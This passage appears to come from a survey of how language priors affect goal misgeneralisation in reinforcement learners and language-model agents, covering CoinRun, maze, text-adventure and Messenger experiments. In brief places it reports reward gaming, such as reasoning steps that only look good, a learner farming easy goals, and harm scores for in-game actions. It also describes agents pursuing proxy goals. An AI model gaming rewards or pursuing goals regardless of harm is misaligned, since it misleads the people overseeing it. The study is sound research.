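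The designer's instruction identified the goal, but it was the same in every training example, so it could not help predict which action the expert would take. The policy could imitate the expert perfectly without connecting the word "coin" to anything on the screen.

Kim and colleagues' alternative makes the instruction produce a signal that changes during play. They used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text that converts both into vectors. At each step t, the reward is the cosine similarity between the vector of the current screen o_t and that of the instruction x:

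r(o_t, x) = cos( f_image(o_t), f_text(x) )

The return R_t is the sum of these rewards from step t to the end of the game. The policy learns to predict the expert's next action from the recent screens and this return. During testing, it starts with a high target return and updates the target at each step using the measured similarity. How well a screen fits the instruction therefore affects the target return, which can change the policy's action.

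A second version also adds layers on top of CLIP and fine-tunes them on the expert's games. One training objective makes the reward change smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, and the other helps the model ignore backgrounds and textures.

Policies trained with the CLIP reward or its fine-tuned version both beat the policy with the fixed instruction in CoinRun, the cheese maze and the line maze. In a further test, a blue gem in a random place replaced the coin, and the instruction was changed to match. The policy with the fixed instruction scored 63.99 percent, against 77.05 percent with the CLIP reward and 79.06 percent with the fine-tuned version. These scores are success rates divided by the success rate of an expert trained on the test levels.

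The first policy could have scored 64 percent without looking for the gem. Armstrong and colleagues' baseline shows that running right can collect more than half of randomly placed coins by accident. The levels in the two studies may differ in difficulty, but the improvement over the fixed instruction is better evidence than any single score.

In a harder version of the line maze, the agent had to reach a red diagonal line rather than a yellow gem or a red straight line. The policy with the fixed instruction scored 21.21 percent, the CLIP version 33.33 percent and the fine-tuned version 38.38 percent. An agent that picked one of the three objects at random and always reached it would succeed about a third of the time. The CLIP reward helped, but these results don't show that the agent could reliably tell which object the instruction described.

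### How much the pretraining contributed

To measure what pretraining added, Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller model that they trained from scratch on the expert's games. The table compares this smaller model with the fine-tuned CLIP.

| Game | Levels | Score with pretrained CLIP, fine-tuned | Score with a model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Training | 90.28% | 77.08% |
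| CoinRun | Coin moved | 72.36% | 62.48% |
| Cheese maze | Training | 75.47% | 18.87% |
| Cheese maze | Cheese moved | 36.13% | 32.52% |
| Line maze | Training | 64.18% | 22.51% |
| Line maze | Yellow gem and red line | 40.95% | 37.62% |

Pretraining made a large difference on the training levels of the mazes but a small one on the test levels, which reveal which goal an agent pursues. In the line maze, the test difference of about 3 points is smaller than the variation between runs. The training and test scores are not directly comparable because each is relative to a different expert.

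On the test levels, pretraining helped most clearly in CoinRun, where the gain was about 10 points. But the model trained from scratch was also smaller, so part of that gain could come from the pretrained model's larger size. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 63.32 percent with the coin moved, almost the same as the model trained from scratch. Neither general knowledge of images and text nor training on the game was enough by itself for the best result.

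All the policies, including the one with the fixed instruction, used another pretrained model, M3AE, to process their screens. The study therefore compares different ways of using pretrained components, not an agent that has a language prior with one that learns purely from pixels.

The improvement may not have depended on words. Kim and colleagues gave some policies a picture of the goal instead of a sentence. A policy rewarded for the similarity between the current screen and this picture performed about as well as the one with the CLIP text reward, and better than a policy that only received the picture as an additional input. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a signal that changed as the agent moved.

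CLIP's similarity score can also be too crude to teach a task. *ARM-FM* (2025) used it as the reward in three MiniGrid tasks, and the learner made no progress on any of them. MiniGrid is a family of simple grid worlds, including DoorKey, that show objects as plain symbols, so the text had to explain that the red triangle was the agent and the green square was the goal room. Kim and colleagues' policies learned by imitating expert games, so the similarity score only had to guide skills they already had.

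### GPT-4 as a supervisor in the cheese maze

A language model can also look for a proxy goal in another agent's training setup. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo and the cheese maze. They trained an agent with the cheese in a region of varying size around the upper right corner and paused training after two thirds of the planned 75 million steps. They then gave GPT-4 samples of the agent's routes, with the mazes written as grids of numbers. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the training setup did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

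The prompts supplied both the intended goal and the kind of problem to look for, so GPT-4 did not have to identify the goal itself. The example in the paper describes a mouse that "needs to learn to get the cheese" and training that seems to work well. This is followed by a request for settings in which the mouse would fail to reach the cheese despite having succeeded in training.

The sample answer lists eight possible problems. The second is that the agent may learn to go to a fixed location, and the others include moving walls, larger mazes and "fake cheeses". Someone could write most of this list without seeing the routes. Asking the same question about an agent trained with the cheese in random places would show whether GPT-4 was detecting the fixed-location problem or listing common ones.

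The next step was to turn GPT-4's judgments into a reward. The researchers followed its suggestion to vary the position of the cheese and recorded 158 routes in mazes with the cheese anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these routes and chose the better one in each. Because it favoured whichever route came second, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on the assumption that the probability of preferring route 1 depends on the total rewards S₁ and S₂ of the two routes:

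P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(S₁) / ( exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) )

The agent finished its training on the original mazes, with the cheese still near the corner, but with the new reward. For seven of the ten region sizes, it did better on randomly placed cheese than an agent that kept the original reward, and for the other three it did about as well. The gain was largest at size 4.

There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner and even a perfect reward model could not have penalised the agent for going there.

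Nait El Barj and Sautory emphasise that GPT-4 could supervise a task it could not perform. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77 percent of 100 examples, half of which were successful, but solved only 10 percent of 50 mazes itself. However, the prompt had told GPT-4 what counted as success, and a few lines of code could check more accurately whether a route ended at the cheese. Much of the improvement may have come from the mazes with randomly placed cheese, which provided the information missing from the original training.

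### The argument that language agents avoid these mistakes

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built around language models largely avoid goal misgeneralisation. Their language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, whereas a policy learned from rewards has no written statement of its goal. The agent repeatedly calls a language model to record what it observes and to plan how to reach its goal. They contend that a goal in ordinary language has a clear meaning even in unfamiliar situations, so the agent can work out what the goal requires there.

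They apply this to two kinds of mistake. In keys-and-chests, the learner treated a means as an end, because collecting keys had reliably led to rewards. A language agent that knows it should open chests, and that keys help it do so, would collect only as many keys as it needs. In the line maze, training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, but a designer can tell a language agent which to care about.

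The argument is strongest as a point about communication, because a sentence can distinguish between two goals that fit a million training levels equally well. But in both examples somebody states the goal, so the argument has little to do with inferring it from the environment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that a language agent could use reasoning to determine the intended goal even where colour and shape always went together. Without an instruction, though, it is hard to see what that reasoning would be based on in the case of a yellow diagonal line.

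One commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that a sentence stored in an agent need not work as its plain meaning suggests. For example, a programmer could write an agent that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it before acting. The philosophers replied that what matters is whether we can recover the meaning of the sentences from the agent's design, and that in this case we can. This answers the contrived example, but leaves open whether a trained model will always act on the sentence it has stored.

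The same commenter largely accepted the point about keys. In a quick test, GPT-4 planned to take only the keys it needed once the commenter had explained that any key opened any chest and worked only once. According to another comment, training could bring the problem back, because an agent rewarded for reasoning steps that look good may learn to produce impressive steps instead of achieving the result people want. On the Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini post, another commenter asked what would happen when the world changed so much that the underlying model lacked the concepts to reason about it.

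Experimental evidence also counts against the strong form of the argument. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, whose values the model had to request. Given "6 + 2", Gopher responded with "What's 6?" before answering, although its prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. It had learned from the examples to ask at least one question, and it followed that pattern over the written instruction. Gopher is an old model, and a current one might well avoid this mistake.

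The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues are closer to keys-and-chests. GPT-OSS-20B had the location of its goal square but still sometimes collected a key that opened nothing. Rewards in those grids cannot have caused this behaviour, so pretraining may lead a language agent to treat means as ends. Some robot controllers also fail to follow their instructions when a scene suggests a familiar task.

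Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that a biased prompt can lead a model to generate arguments for a wrong answer. They reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that the bias did not mislead GPT-4 when they tested it. But a misleading object in the environment can also bias a model, even if nobody writes a biased prompt, because the model receives it as an ordinary observation.

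### CoinRun without a stated goal

We found no published test in which a language model or vision-language model had to work out the goal of CoinRun without instructions. The closest test we found is in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), where GPT-4o played Atari games with a prompt that listed only the available actions. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, it correctly identified goals such as retrieving a key or jumping over a pit, but consistently failed to achieve them. Both games are well known, so GPT-4o might have learned about them from its training data.

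A test in CoinRun would have the same problem, since a recent model's training data may include descriptions of the agent that ran past the coin. Replacing the coin with an unfamiliar object would reduce this risk but also remove the semantic cue. A better design might use new games in which the positions of the object and the end of the level vary independently, with familiar objects in some versions and plain blocks in others.

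A language prior might not favour the coin. In many platform games, coins are optional and the player wins by reaching the end of the level. A model with this prior could reasonably infer from the training levels that the goal was to reach the right-hand end.

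## Text adventures: reinforcement learners and language models

In a text adventure, the environment consists entirely of words, so an agent can use semantic cues without having to recognise a coin in pixels. The player reads a description of a place, types a short command and reads what happens next. In Zork I, one of the best-known text adventures, the living room contains a trophy case, a door nailed shut and a large oriental rug. Typing "move rug" uncovers a closed trap door, and "open trap" reveals a staircase into the dark. The description gives no hint that the rug hides anything, but people who have read about secret passages may well look under it. They may also guess that the trophy case is for trophies, and the player does earn points by finding treasures and putting them there.

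Researchers usually run such games through Jericho, a collection that Hausknecht and colleagues published in 2020. Its games were written for people to enjoy. The 54 Jericho games in *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) range from an ordinary office worker's morning to a horror story in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. Most of the games award points for progress, which a reinforcement learner receives as its reward.

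A player can type anything, but a game accepts relatively few commands. Researchers therefore usually give reinforcement learners a list of valid actions, meaning commands that would change something at that moment. The list reveals a lot about the game. If it includes "unlock box", there must be a locked box nearby, and if it includes "move rug", the agent doesn't have to think of moving the rug itself. Cui and colleagues found that such a list raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 18 to 39 percent in computer-generated cooking games.

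### Replacing the words with codes

Since everything in these games is text, it seems obvious that an agent must understand text to do well. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested this on DRRN (Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network), then one of the best reinforcement learners for text games. DRRN learns a function Q(o, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent reads observation o and types command a:

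Q(o, a) = g( f_o(o), f_a(a) )

Here f_o and f_a are networks that turn the two texts into vectors, and g is a network that turns the pair of vectors into a number. Training works on stored steps, each of which consists of an observation o, a command a, the reward r and the next observation o′. It adjusts the networks to reduce the squared error

( r + γ · max_a′ Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) )²

where γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The estimate for each step thus moves towards the reward received plus the best estimate available at the next step. During play, the agent picks from the valid actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so it mostly chooses commands with high estimates but sometimes tries others.

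The networks f_o and f_a learn only from the game's points, so DRRN has no language prior and is the text equivalent of a pixel-based learner.

Yao and colleagues compared DRRN with three variants. The first received only the commands and the name of the current location, such as "Living Room". For the second, a hash function replaced every observation and command with a code, and each code stood for a fixed random vector, so two texts that differed by a single word had unrelated representations. This is the most extreme form of masking, and a person would probably find such a game unplayable.

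The third variant was meant to make DRRN rely more on the meaning of the text. Besides estimating rewards, it had to predict the wording of the command that came between two successive observations. This extra training objective is called an inverse-dynamics loss. The agent also received a bonus for reaching situations where it predicted the command badly, much like the curiosity-driven learner of Dubey and colleagues.

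The researchers trained each agent on 12 Jericho games for 100,000 steps, running eight copies of the game at once, and repeated this three times. The table shows average scores as shares of the points available in each game.

| Agent | Average final score | Average best score seen | Zork I, final (of 350) | Pentari, final (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN with full text | 0.21 | 0.38 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
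| Location name only | 0.12 | 0.35 | 29.0 | 21.7 |
| Hash codes | 0.25 | 0.39 | 35.5 | 51.9 |
| Inverse-dynamics loss | 0.23 | 0.40 | 43.1 | 37.2 |

The agent with hash codes did at least as well as the original in every game except Zork I. Removing the words clearly did little harm, but most of the agent's average lead comes from one game, Pentari, so the results are only weak evidence that it helped.

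Cutting the observations down to a location name hurt performance much more, even though it left some readable words. In the game Detective, this agent reached a score of 350 during training but finished with only 86.3, so it could find good sequences of commands but not retain them. It cannot distinguish a living room with the rug in place from the same room with the trap door exposed, although the two call for different commands. DRRN needed the text to tell situations apart, and codes do that as well as sentences.

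### Why one game can be memorised

DRRN played the same game thousands of times, and the researchers scored it on that game. The game responded to the same commands in nearly the same way each time, and the list of valid actions limited the choices. Under these conditions, an agent can simply memorize which ordered pairs of codes led to points. DRRN never had to play an unfamiliar game, where knowing what a lantern is would help.

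Random events do not change this result much. The main experiment had fixed such events in advance, including the thief's unpredictable appearances in Zork I. When Yao and colleagues let them vary from episode to episode, the original agent, the hash agent and the inverse-dynamics agent all averaged about 17 percent. They ran each game only once in this condition, so they could have missed small differences.

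The players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment had never seen the game before, and masking its objects slowed them down a great deal. Testing an agent in the same environment it trained in can therefore make a language prior look worthless, even if that prior would be decisive for a newcomer.

A transfer test came closer to the newcomer's situation. The researchers froze text encoders trained on Zork I and trained the rest of the agent on Zork III for 10,000 steps. With the encoders from the inverse-dynamics variant, the agent scored about 1 point out of 7. Agents that learned Zork III from scratch scored about 0.4 after ten times as many steps, and the hash agent, which had nothing to carry over, scored about 0.3. The agent with the original DRRN encoders scored even lower, possibly because they had overfitted to the rewards of Zork I.

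So knowledge of words carried over to a second game, but only when training forced the encoder to preserve it. One point out of seven is not much, and the researchers had chosen the two most similar games in the collection. The knowledge also came from a single game's text, which is tiny compared with what a language model is trained on.

### Words and codes together

Although codes work well, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* that an agent needs more than codes. They kept DRRN's text encoders and added codes as a kind of memory. The codes stood for the current location with the names of the rooms next to it, and for the latest description of every room visited so far. This let the agent take account of things it could no longer see, such as a lantern it had left in another room.

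Over six games, the average normalised score rose from 0.28 to 0.36. When the researchers then removed the text encoders and left only the codes, the average fell to 0.21. In Zork I, the score fell from 51.2 points to 4.1. Even with a code for the game's exact internal state, the agent without text averaged only 0.22.

This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which hash codes alone averaged 0.34 on the same six games, but the codes in the two experiments cover different things. The earlier agent had separate codes for the observation, the inventory and the room description, so two situations with the same inventory still shared part of their representation. When one code covers the entire state, the codes for a house with a window ajar and the same house with the window open have nothing in common, and the agent has to learn about each from scratch.

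So a learner does need some notion of which situations are alike, and text is a good source of it. But this notion is much less than knowledge of what things are for, and is closer to the preference for visual similarity that Dubey and colleagues found in their pixel-based learner. Gu and colleagues also chose games in which remembering unseen things was likely to matter, and their program identified a room's neighbours by trying every exit and then resetting the game.

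### Pretrained models at the same games

A pretrained language model starts Zork I with the knowledge that lanterns give light and dark cellars are dangerous. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (Zhang and Long, 2025) compares the scores of several such models with published results for reinforcement learners on nine Jericho games. In Zork I, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 30 points in runs of 250 steps, while DRRN scored 32.6 after training. o3-mini had to write its own commands, whereas DRRN chose them from a list.

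In Detective, however, DRRN scored 197.8 and o3-mini only 20. Language models also sometimes failed at inferences that ought to suit them. In the living room of Zork I, an agent built on language models often ignored the rug or typed "hit rug". Zhang and Long gave their agents a harness that kept a map, a record of commands that had worked and a summary of earlier successes and failures. With it, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 9 to 39.7 points in Zork I, so its low score was due largely to a lack of memory and practice. Other researchers use a language model to reward a separate learner, for example in the dungeon game NetHack.

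*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) tested 22 language models on 25 games by Infocom, the company that dominated the genre in the 1980s. Each model could type up to 500 commands and return to any earlier point in the game. At every step it received the whole history of its game and the text of printed material from the original packaging, which some puzzles require. In a second condition it also received the official hint booklets, whose hints for each puzzle start vague and become more explicit.

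The researchers marked checkpoints on the way to the end of each game and counted how many a model passed, because the games' own points often reward exploration or replaying rather than progress with the story. Without the hints, GPT-5 made the most progress, at 37.8 percent, and no model finished a game. With the hints, GPT-5 reached 70.0 percent and finished five games, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 68.0 percent and finished four.

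These models are from 2025, and newer ones play much better. Cui and colleagues have extended TALES with runs up to October 2026. With 100 commands per game, GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 percent on the 54 Jericho games, the highest result of any model. A hundred commands is too few for many of these games, and even following a walkthrough earns only 58.2 percent of the points in that many. With 500 commands, GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 57.0 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the walkthrough.

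Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in Zork I in all five of its runs. In an earlier experiment in the same series, OpenAI's o3 earned 20.9 percent of the points after 1,000 commands.

GPT-6 Astra averages about 74 percent on the 12 games of the hashing experiment, roughly twice the average of the best scores DRRN reached in training. DRRN did better only in Inhumane. The comparison is rough because the agents had different numbers of commands per game. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the language prior, because GPT-6 Astra can reason at length and its training data may include solutions to the games.

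Where the models still fail, the cause usually seems to be poor execution. Most of the models that Cui and colleagues studied in detail ran out of commands after long, fruitless searches. Over half of their runs contained repeating cycles of actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku once typed "pray" for 36 steps because a message in Zork I suggested that prayers may be answered.

### What the researchers told the models

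How well these scores measure a model's ability to identify a goal depends on what the prompt told it. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on Zork I under two prompts, five times each. The basic prompt named the game but did not state its aim, while the advanced one explained the aim and how to play.

| Test | Aim given in the prompt | Other information |
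|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Finish the game | Name of the game, maximum score and printed material, with hint booklets in one condition |
| Cui and colleagues | Finish the game with the highest score | Advice to try the "help" command when stuck |
| Gerrits, basic prompt | None | Name of the game |
| Gerrits, advanced prompt | Collect treasures and put them in the trophy case | Commands, combat, strategy and the history of the setting |

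An instruction to finish the game leaves much unspecified, as it did for the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. Only Gerrits's advanced prompt explained what finishing involved.

Stating the aim in the prompt made no visible difference. The models earned less than 10 percent of the points on average under either prompt, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, earned about 75 of 350. The models may not have needed to be told the aim, because they had inferred it or recalled it from the name "Zork". Or they may have played too badly for the aim to matter.

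An episode under the advanced prompt supports the second explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 was carrying too much to climb a chimney, so it dropped its treasures. It then reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it and went back through the trap door, which locked behind it again. Its written reasoning had already mentioned the need to deposit treasures in the trophy case, so it had clearly identified the goal. With only five runs for each combination, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from stating the goal.

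The low scores are out of date, because Claude Opus 5.5 has since scored higher in the same game. Repeating the comparison with a model that plays well would be more informative, because poor play could no longer hide the effect of the prompt.

### Acts that the game rewards and people condemn

A player of Zork I is supposed to fight and carry off treasure, which people would condemn outside a game. Text adventures can therefore show whether a model pursues a goal regardless of what it has to do to reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues built the Jiminy Cricket benchmark for this purpose in 2021. It combines a measure of progress in Infocom games with annotations of how morally bad, if at all, the possible actions are.

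Phan and colleagues adopted these annotations for TextQuests. An action counts as harmful if it does some harm, even if there might be a good reason for it. A game's harm score is the total severity of all such actions, and the overall score is the average across the 25 games.

Without hints, GPT-5 had a harm score of 17.2, Grok 4 had 30.4, and Llama 4 Scout had only 7.4. Llama's low score is weak evidence that it avoids harm, since it got through less than 5 percent of the story and had few opportunities to do any. Grok 4 and o3 are easier to compare because they made almost equal progress (31.2 and 30.9 percent). The harm score of o3 was 18.7, so a model could get that far while doing less harm than Grok 4 did.

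The total does not separate harm that the game rewards from harm that achieves nothing. Other figures suggest that much of the harm achieves nothing. When the games without hints ran for 800 steps instead of 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8, but its progress rose only from 23.2 to 25.4 percent. The hint booklets nearly doubled o3's progress, while its harm score fell slightly.

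The measure therefore does not directly show whether models avoid harmful acts that the game rewards. A direct test would separately count the harm that every solution requires and check whether a model looks for a way around it or gives up the points. Even then, a model that kills a monster in a fantasy game may be doing what the designer wanted, and may know that it is playing a game. In the terms used earlier, refusing to kill the monster would mean identifying the goal and declining to adopt it.

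### Models that remember the solution

The main objection to using these games is that the models may have been trained on the solutions. People have been publishing solutions to Infocom games for decades, and a model that remembers them doesn't need to work out what a rug or a trophy case is for. Like a language prior, this memory comes from pretraining on text, but unlike the prior, it doesn't help in a new game.

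There is direct evidence of such memories. A summary of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on the first step of Zork I includes the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing the same game, referred to the danger of a grue, a monster that lurks in the dark, before the game had mentioned one. Claude Opus 5 earned 32.2 percent of the points in Zork I within 100 commands, slightly more than Jericho's walkthrough earns in as many commands. That would be surprising for an agent exploring the game for the first time.

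Gerrits took the low scores in the Zork study as a sign that the models had little or no memory of solutions. That inference is weak, because a model can have memorised a solution and still fail to carry it out. *FlashAdventure* (2025), which tested models on graphical adventure games, also quizzed them about specific situations in the games. GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge or made things up on three of ten questions. In one case its answer showed knowledge of something in the game, but it failed to perform the corresponding action when it played. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such knowledge and played better.

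Cui and colleagues think the change lies in this ability to carry out a plan. Earlier models would begin a remembered sequence of commands and get lost after the first death or unexpected event, while GPT-6 Astra finds its way back and continues. If they are right, part of the jump in scores since 2025 reflects better execution of remembered plans and is not evidence that models have become better at inferring what the player is meant to do.

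Memory cannot explain everything, though. If GPT-5 could recall and use complete solutions, the hint booklets should not have raised its progress from 38 to 70 percent. Spellbreaker is another Infocom game with its own official hints, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both earned only 11.7 percent of its points in 500 commands. The walkthrough earns all of the points within that limit, so the models either do not remember the solution well or cannot follow it.

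### Games without a published solution

Using a game that no model has read about removes the problem. Later experiments on language models instead use a known game with its objects renamed.

TALES includes several sets of games that researchers wrote or generated to test agents. The best models now score between 90 and 100 percent on nearly all of these, so they can evidently play without a published walkthrough. But most of these games are short and give the player instructions. The cooking games, for instance, provide a recipe and take fewer than 14 steps on average. They also date from a 2018 competition, so they are not strictly new. Jordan (2025) similarly built an adventure for language models that play without extra assistance, and the game gives the model a task.

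*claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a somewhat harder game that a blogger wrote in April 2026. The player has to collect three keys in ten rooms and use them on a final door. The hardest puzzle is a rotating room, which requires finding a crank handle in one place and fitting it in another. An agent using Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve the game, though its harness may have contributed to the success.

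The most telling case comes from Cui and colleagues, who let GPT-6 Astra play Break-In, a less documented game, with the built-in hints switched off. In the game, a cockerel guards a chicken coop, and the player can find a red hat. At step 177, the model's reasoning linked the hat to the cockerel because roosters have a prominent red comb. The model put the hat on at step 217. At step 231, the cockerel looked closely at the player's head and let the player into the coop.

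This is a clear example of a model using a language prior. The puzzle makes sense only to somebody who knows what a cockerel looks like, and the game's rewards could not have taught the model that beforehand. DRRN could have found the same solution only by wearing the hat in the right place by chance. But this is one puzzle from one run, chosen because the model solved it, and even a less documented game may have left some trace in the training data.

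Cui and colleagues point out that any human-written game becomes useless as a test once transcripts of it enter the next set of training data. They suggest using games that do not exist until the test begins, with one model writing, another playing and a human in between. The prompt could leave out the aim, so that the player would have to work it out from the rooms, as a newcomer to Zork might on seeing an empty trophy case.

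## Reinforcement learners that take goals and rewards from language

DRRN learned to play Zork I from points alone, while GPT-6 Astra brought a language model's knowledge to the game. Other systems combine the two approaches by having a learner practise through trial and error while text or a language model supplies part of the goal or reward. The language prior has almost no influence in Messenger, a set of games where a manual states what every figure is for. It has more influence in ELLM, which rewards a learner for reaching goals that a language model suggests, and the most in Motif, which derives the reward itself from a language model's judgments.

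### Manuals that override ordinary meanings

Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Messenger to test whether an agent can learn to use a manual. Each game is played on a 10-by-10 grid with an enemy, a message and a goal. The agent has to pick up the message and take it to the goal. It earns 0.5 for picking up the message and 1 for delivering it, but loses the game and receives −1 if it touches an enemy or reaches the goal without the message.

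Twelve kinds of entity, including a dog, a thief, a mage and a plane, can fill these roles. The dog may be the enemy in one game and the goal in the next. Two games that assign the roles differently can look identical, and only the manual distinguishes them. Paid online workers wrote the manual's sentences, such as "the crucial target is held by the wizard".

Messenger assigns roles to figures without regard to what they are, so guessing that a thief is an enemy does not help, though it would be reasonable in most games. The agent also receives each figure as an arbitrary symbol, so at first it cannot connect the word "dog" with anything on the grid. Remembering roles from training does not help either, because if the dog is the goal in a test game, it was never the goal in training.

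The design doesn't remove every use of pretraining, because the manual is in ordinary English and calls the enemy an "adversary" or "the opposition" as often as not. The researchers' own network, EMMA, encodes the manual with BERT, a pretrained language model that stays fixed during training. From each description z, EMMA computes a key k_z, used for matching, and a value v_z, which carries the information about the role. Each symbol e has a learned query q_e. EMMA compares the query with all the keys and represents the figure by a weighted sum of the values:

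x_e = Σ_z γ_z · v_z

γ_z = exp( q_e · k_z / √d ) / Σ_z′ exp( q_e · k_z′ / √d )

Here d is the length of the vectors. If the weights are right, the part of the network that chooses actions receives something like "an enemy here and the goal there" instead of "a dog here and a mage there", so it needs only one policy for all games.

EMMA has to learn these weights from the game's rewards. For some figures, counting which words appear with which symbols would be enough, since the plane symbol is the only one that always appears with words for planes. Other figures, such as the mage, sword and orb, always appear together in training, so the agent can learn which symbol is the mage only by touching one and comparing the outcome with the manual.

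Messenger has three stages. In the first, the figures don't move. In the second, they may chase the agent, flee from it or stay still. The third adds enemies that look the same as the message and the goal, so the agent has to match a description such as "fleeing" to how a figure moves. The table shows how often different agents won games with new combinations of figures and roles.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
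|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| The same network, given the correct description for each symbol | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Descriptions matched to symbols by counting words | 66% | 41% | 2.7% |
| txt2π, an earlier network for using manuals | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Expert human players won 98 percent of games in the first two stages and 84 percent in the third. EMMA's failure in the third stage comes from trouble linking words to movement, since the same network won 80 percent of those games when it received the correct matches.

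The txt2π result is the most informative about goals. In the second stage, txt2π won 94 percent of its training games but only 0.3 percent of its test games, which is worse than the roughly 2 percent of training games that a randomly moving agent won. A merely confused agent should do about as well as chance. Hanjie and colleagues say that txt2π overfitted to the roles in training. It may have headed for figures that used to be safe, which would be goal misgeneralization even though its input correctly described every role.

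EMMA depended heavily on the manual. When the researchers deleted one description at random, its win rate in the second stage fell to 33 percent, although an agent could in principle work out the missing role from the other two. It did much better when they gave familiar figures new names, winning 75 percent of games. BERT probably helped, because it already represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. A language prior can therefore help an agent understand a manual even if it doesn't help the agent guess what the manual contains.

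Learning what words mean from rewards becomes harder as the number of instructions grows. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, tested this in a small grid with ten possible destinations. Each instruction was only a number that they had randomly assigned to a destination. A standard algorithm learned from 1,024 recorded runs and usually reached the right place when there were fewer than 16 instructions. Its success rate fell sharply as the number of instructions rose to 512, even when the researchers doubled the size of the network.

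With 512 instructions, each has only two recorded runs on average. The instructions are numbers, so the learner can't tell from them which ones describe the same task. If they were sentences, a learner with a language prior could recognise that "go to the door" and "walk over to the door" mean the same thing and learn from both sets of runs.

Xie and colleagues improved on the standard algorithm without relying on such knowledge. Their learner estimates the whole distribution of future reward, which can differ between two tasks even when the average is the same. It also learns to match each instruction with the runs that carried it out. On unfamiliar tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "put the yellow key next to a green ball", it succeeded 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for the best alternative. The agent has to understand these instructions, but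 it doesn't have to infer the goal because they state it.

### Goals that a language model suggests

A learner with no stated goal can reward itself for reaching new situations, as the curiosity-driven learner of Dubey and colleagues did. But many new situations are pointless. Static on a television never repeats exactly, so such a learner can keep earning reward forever by watching it.

A language prior can help an agent explore by changing which situations count as new. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* that a person would describe every pattern of static as a television with no signal. They measured novelty using the features of models pretrained on images with captions, so that two views of the same scene would count as similar. This made learning 18 to 70 percent more efficient in a simulated house,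 and agents in a simulated city covered about twice as much ground. The prior only distinguished situations from one another, without identifying which ones anybody would want to reach.

ELLM, by Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, uses the prior for that second purpose too. A program describes the learner's current situation in words, including what is in view and what the learner is carrying. A language model receives this description and suggests things to do. A second program then describes what the learner has just done, and the learner earns a reward if this caption resembles one of the suggestions:

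r_t = max_i cos( E(c_t), E(g_i) ) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

Here c_t is the caption of the latest action, g_i are the suggested goals, and E is a pretrained model that converts a sentence into a vector. The learner can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode. Without this rule, it kept repeating a few easy goals. ELLM's goals change with the situation and nobody writes them individually, unlike the fixed instruction used with CLIP in CoinRun.

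Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Players collect materials, make tools and try to stay alive, and the game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. The researchers replaced an all-purpose "do" action with combinations of verbs and nouns, which increased the number of actions from 17 to 260, including nonsensical ones such as drinking a skeleton or attacking water.

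Without any reward from the game, ELLM unlocked about six achievements per episode. Methods that rewarded only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and a learner rewarded directly for sensible goals unlocked about nine. The language model was a better guide than novelty alone, but the altered controls gave it an advantage because they added many nonsensical actions that a language prior, unlike a novelty bonus, can rule out.

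### When the suggestions are wrong

The language model, OpenAI's Codex, also suggested many goals that made no sense. The table compares its suggestions with the goals that earned the learner a reward.

| Kind of goal | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and possible | Chop a tree, attack a skeleton | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | Mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
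| Contrary to common sense | Mine grass, make a diamond, attack a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | Place lava, make a path | 5.0% | 0% |

About a third of the rewards were therefore for actions that made no sense. The researchers counted an action as achieved if the learner tried it in front of the right object, so "attacking" a plant earned a reward even if it accomplished nothing.

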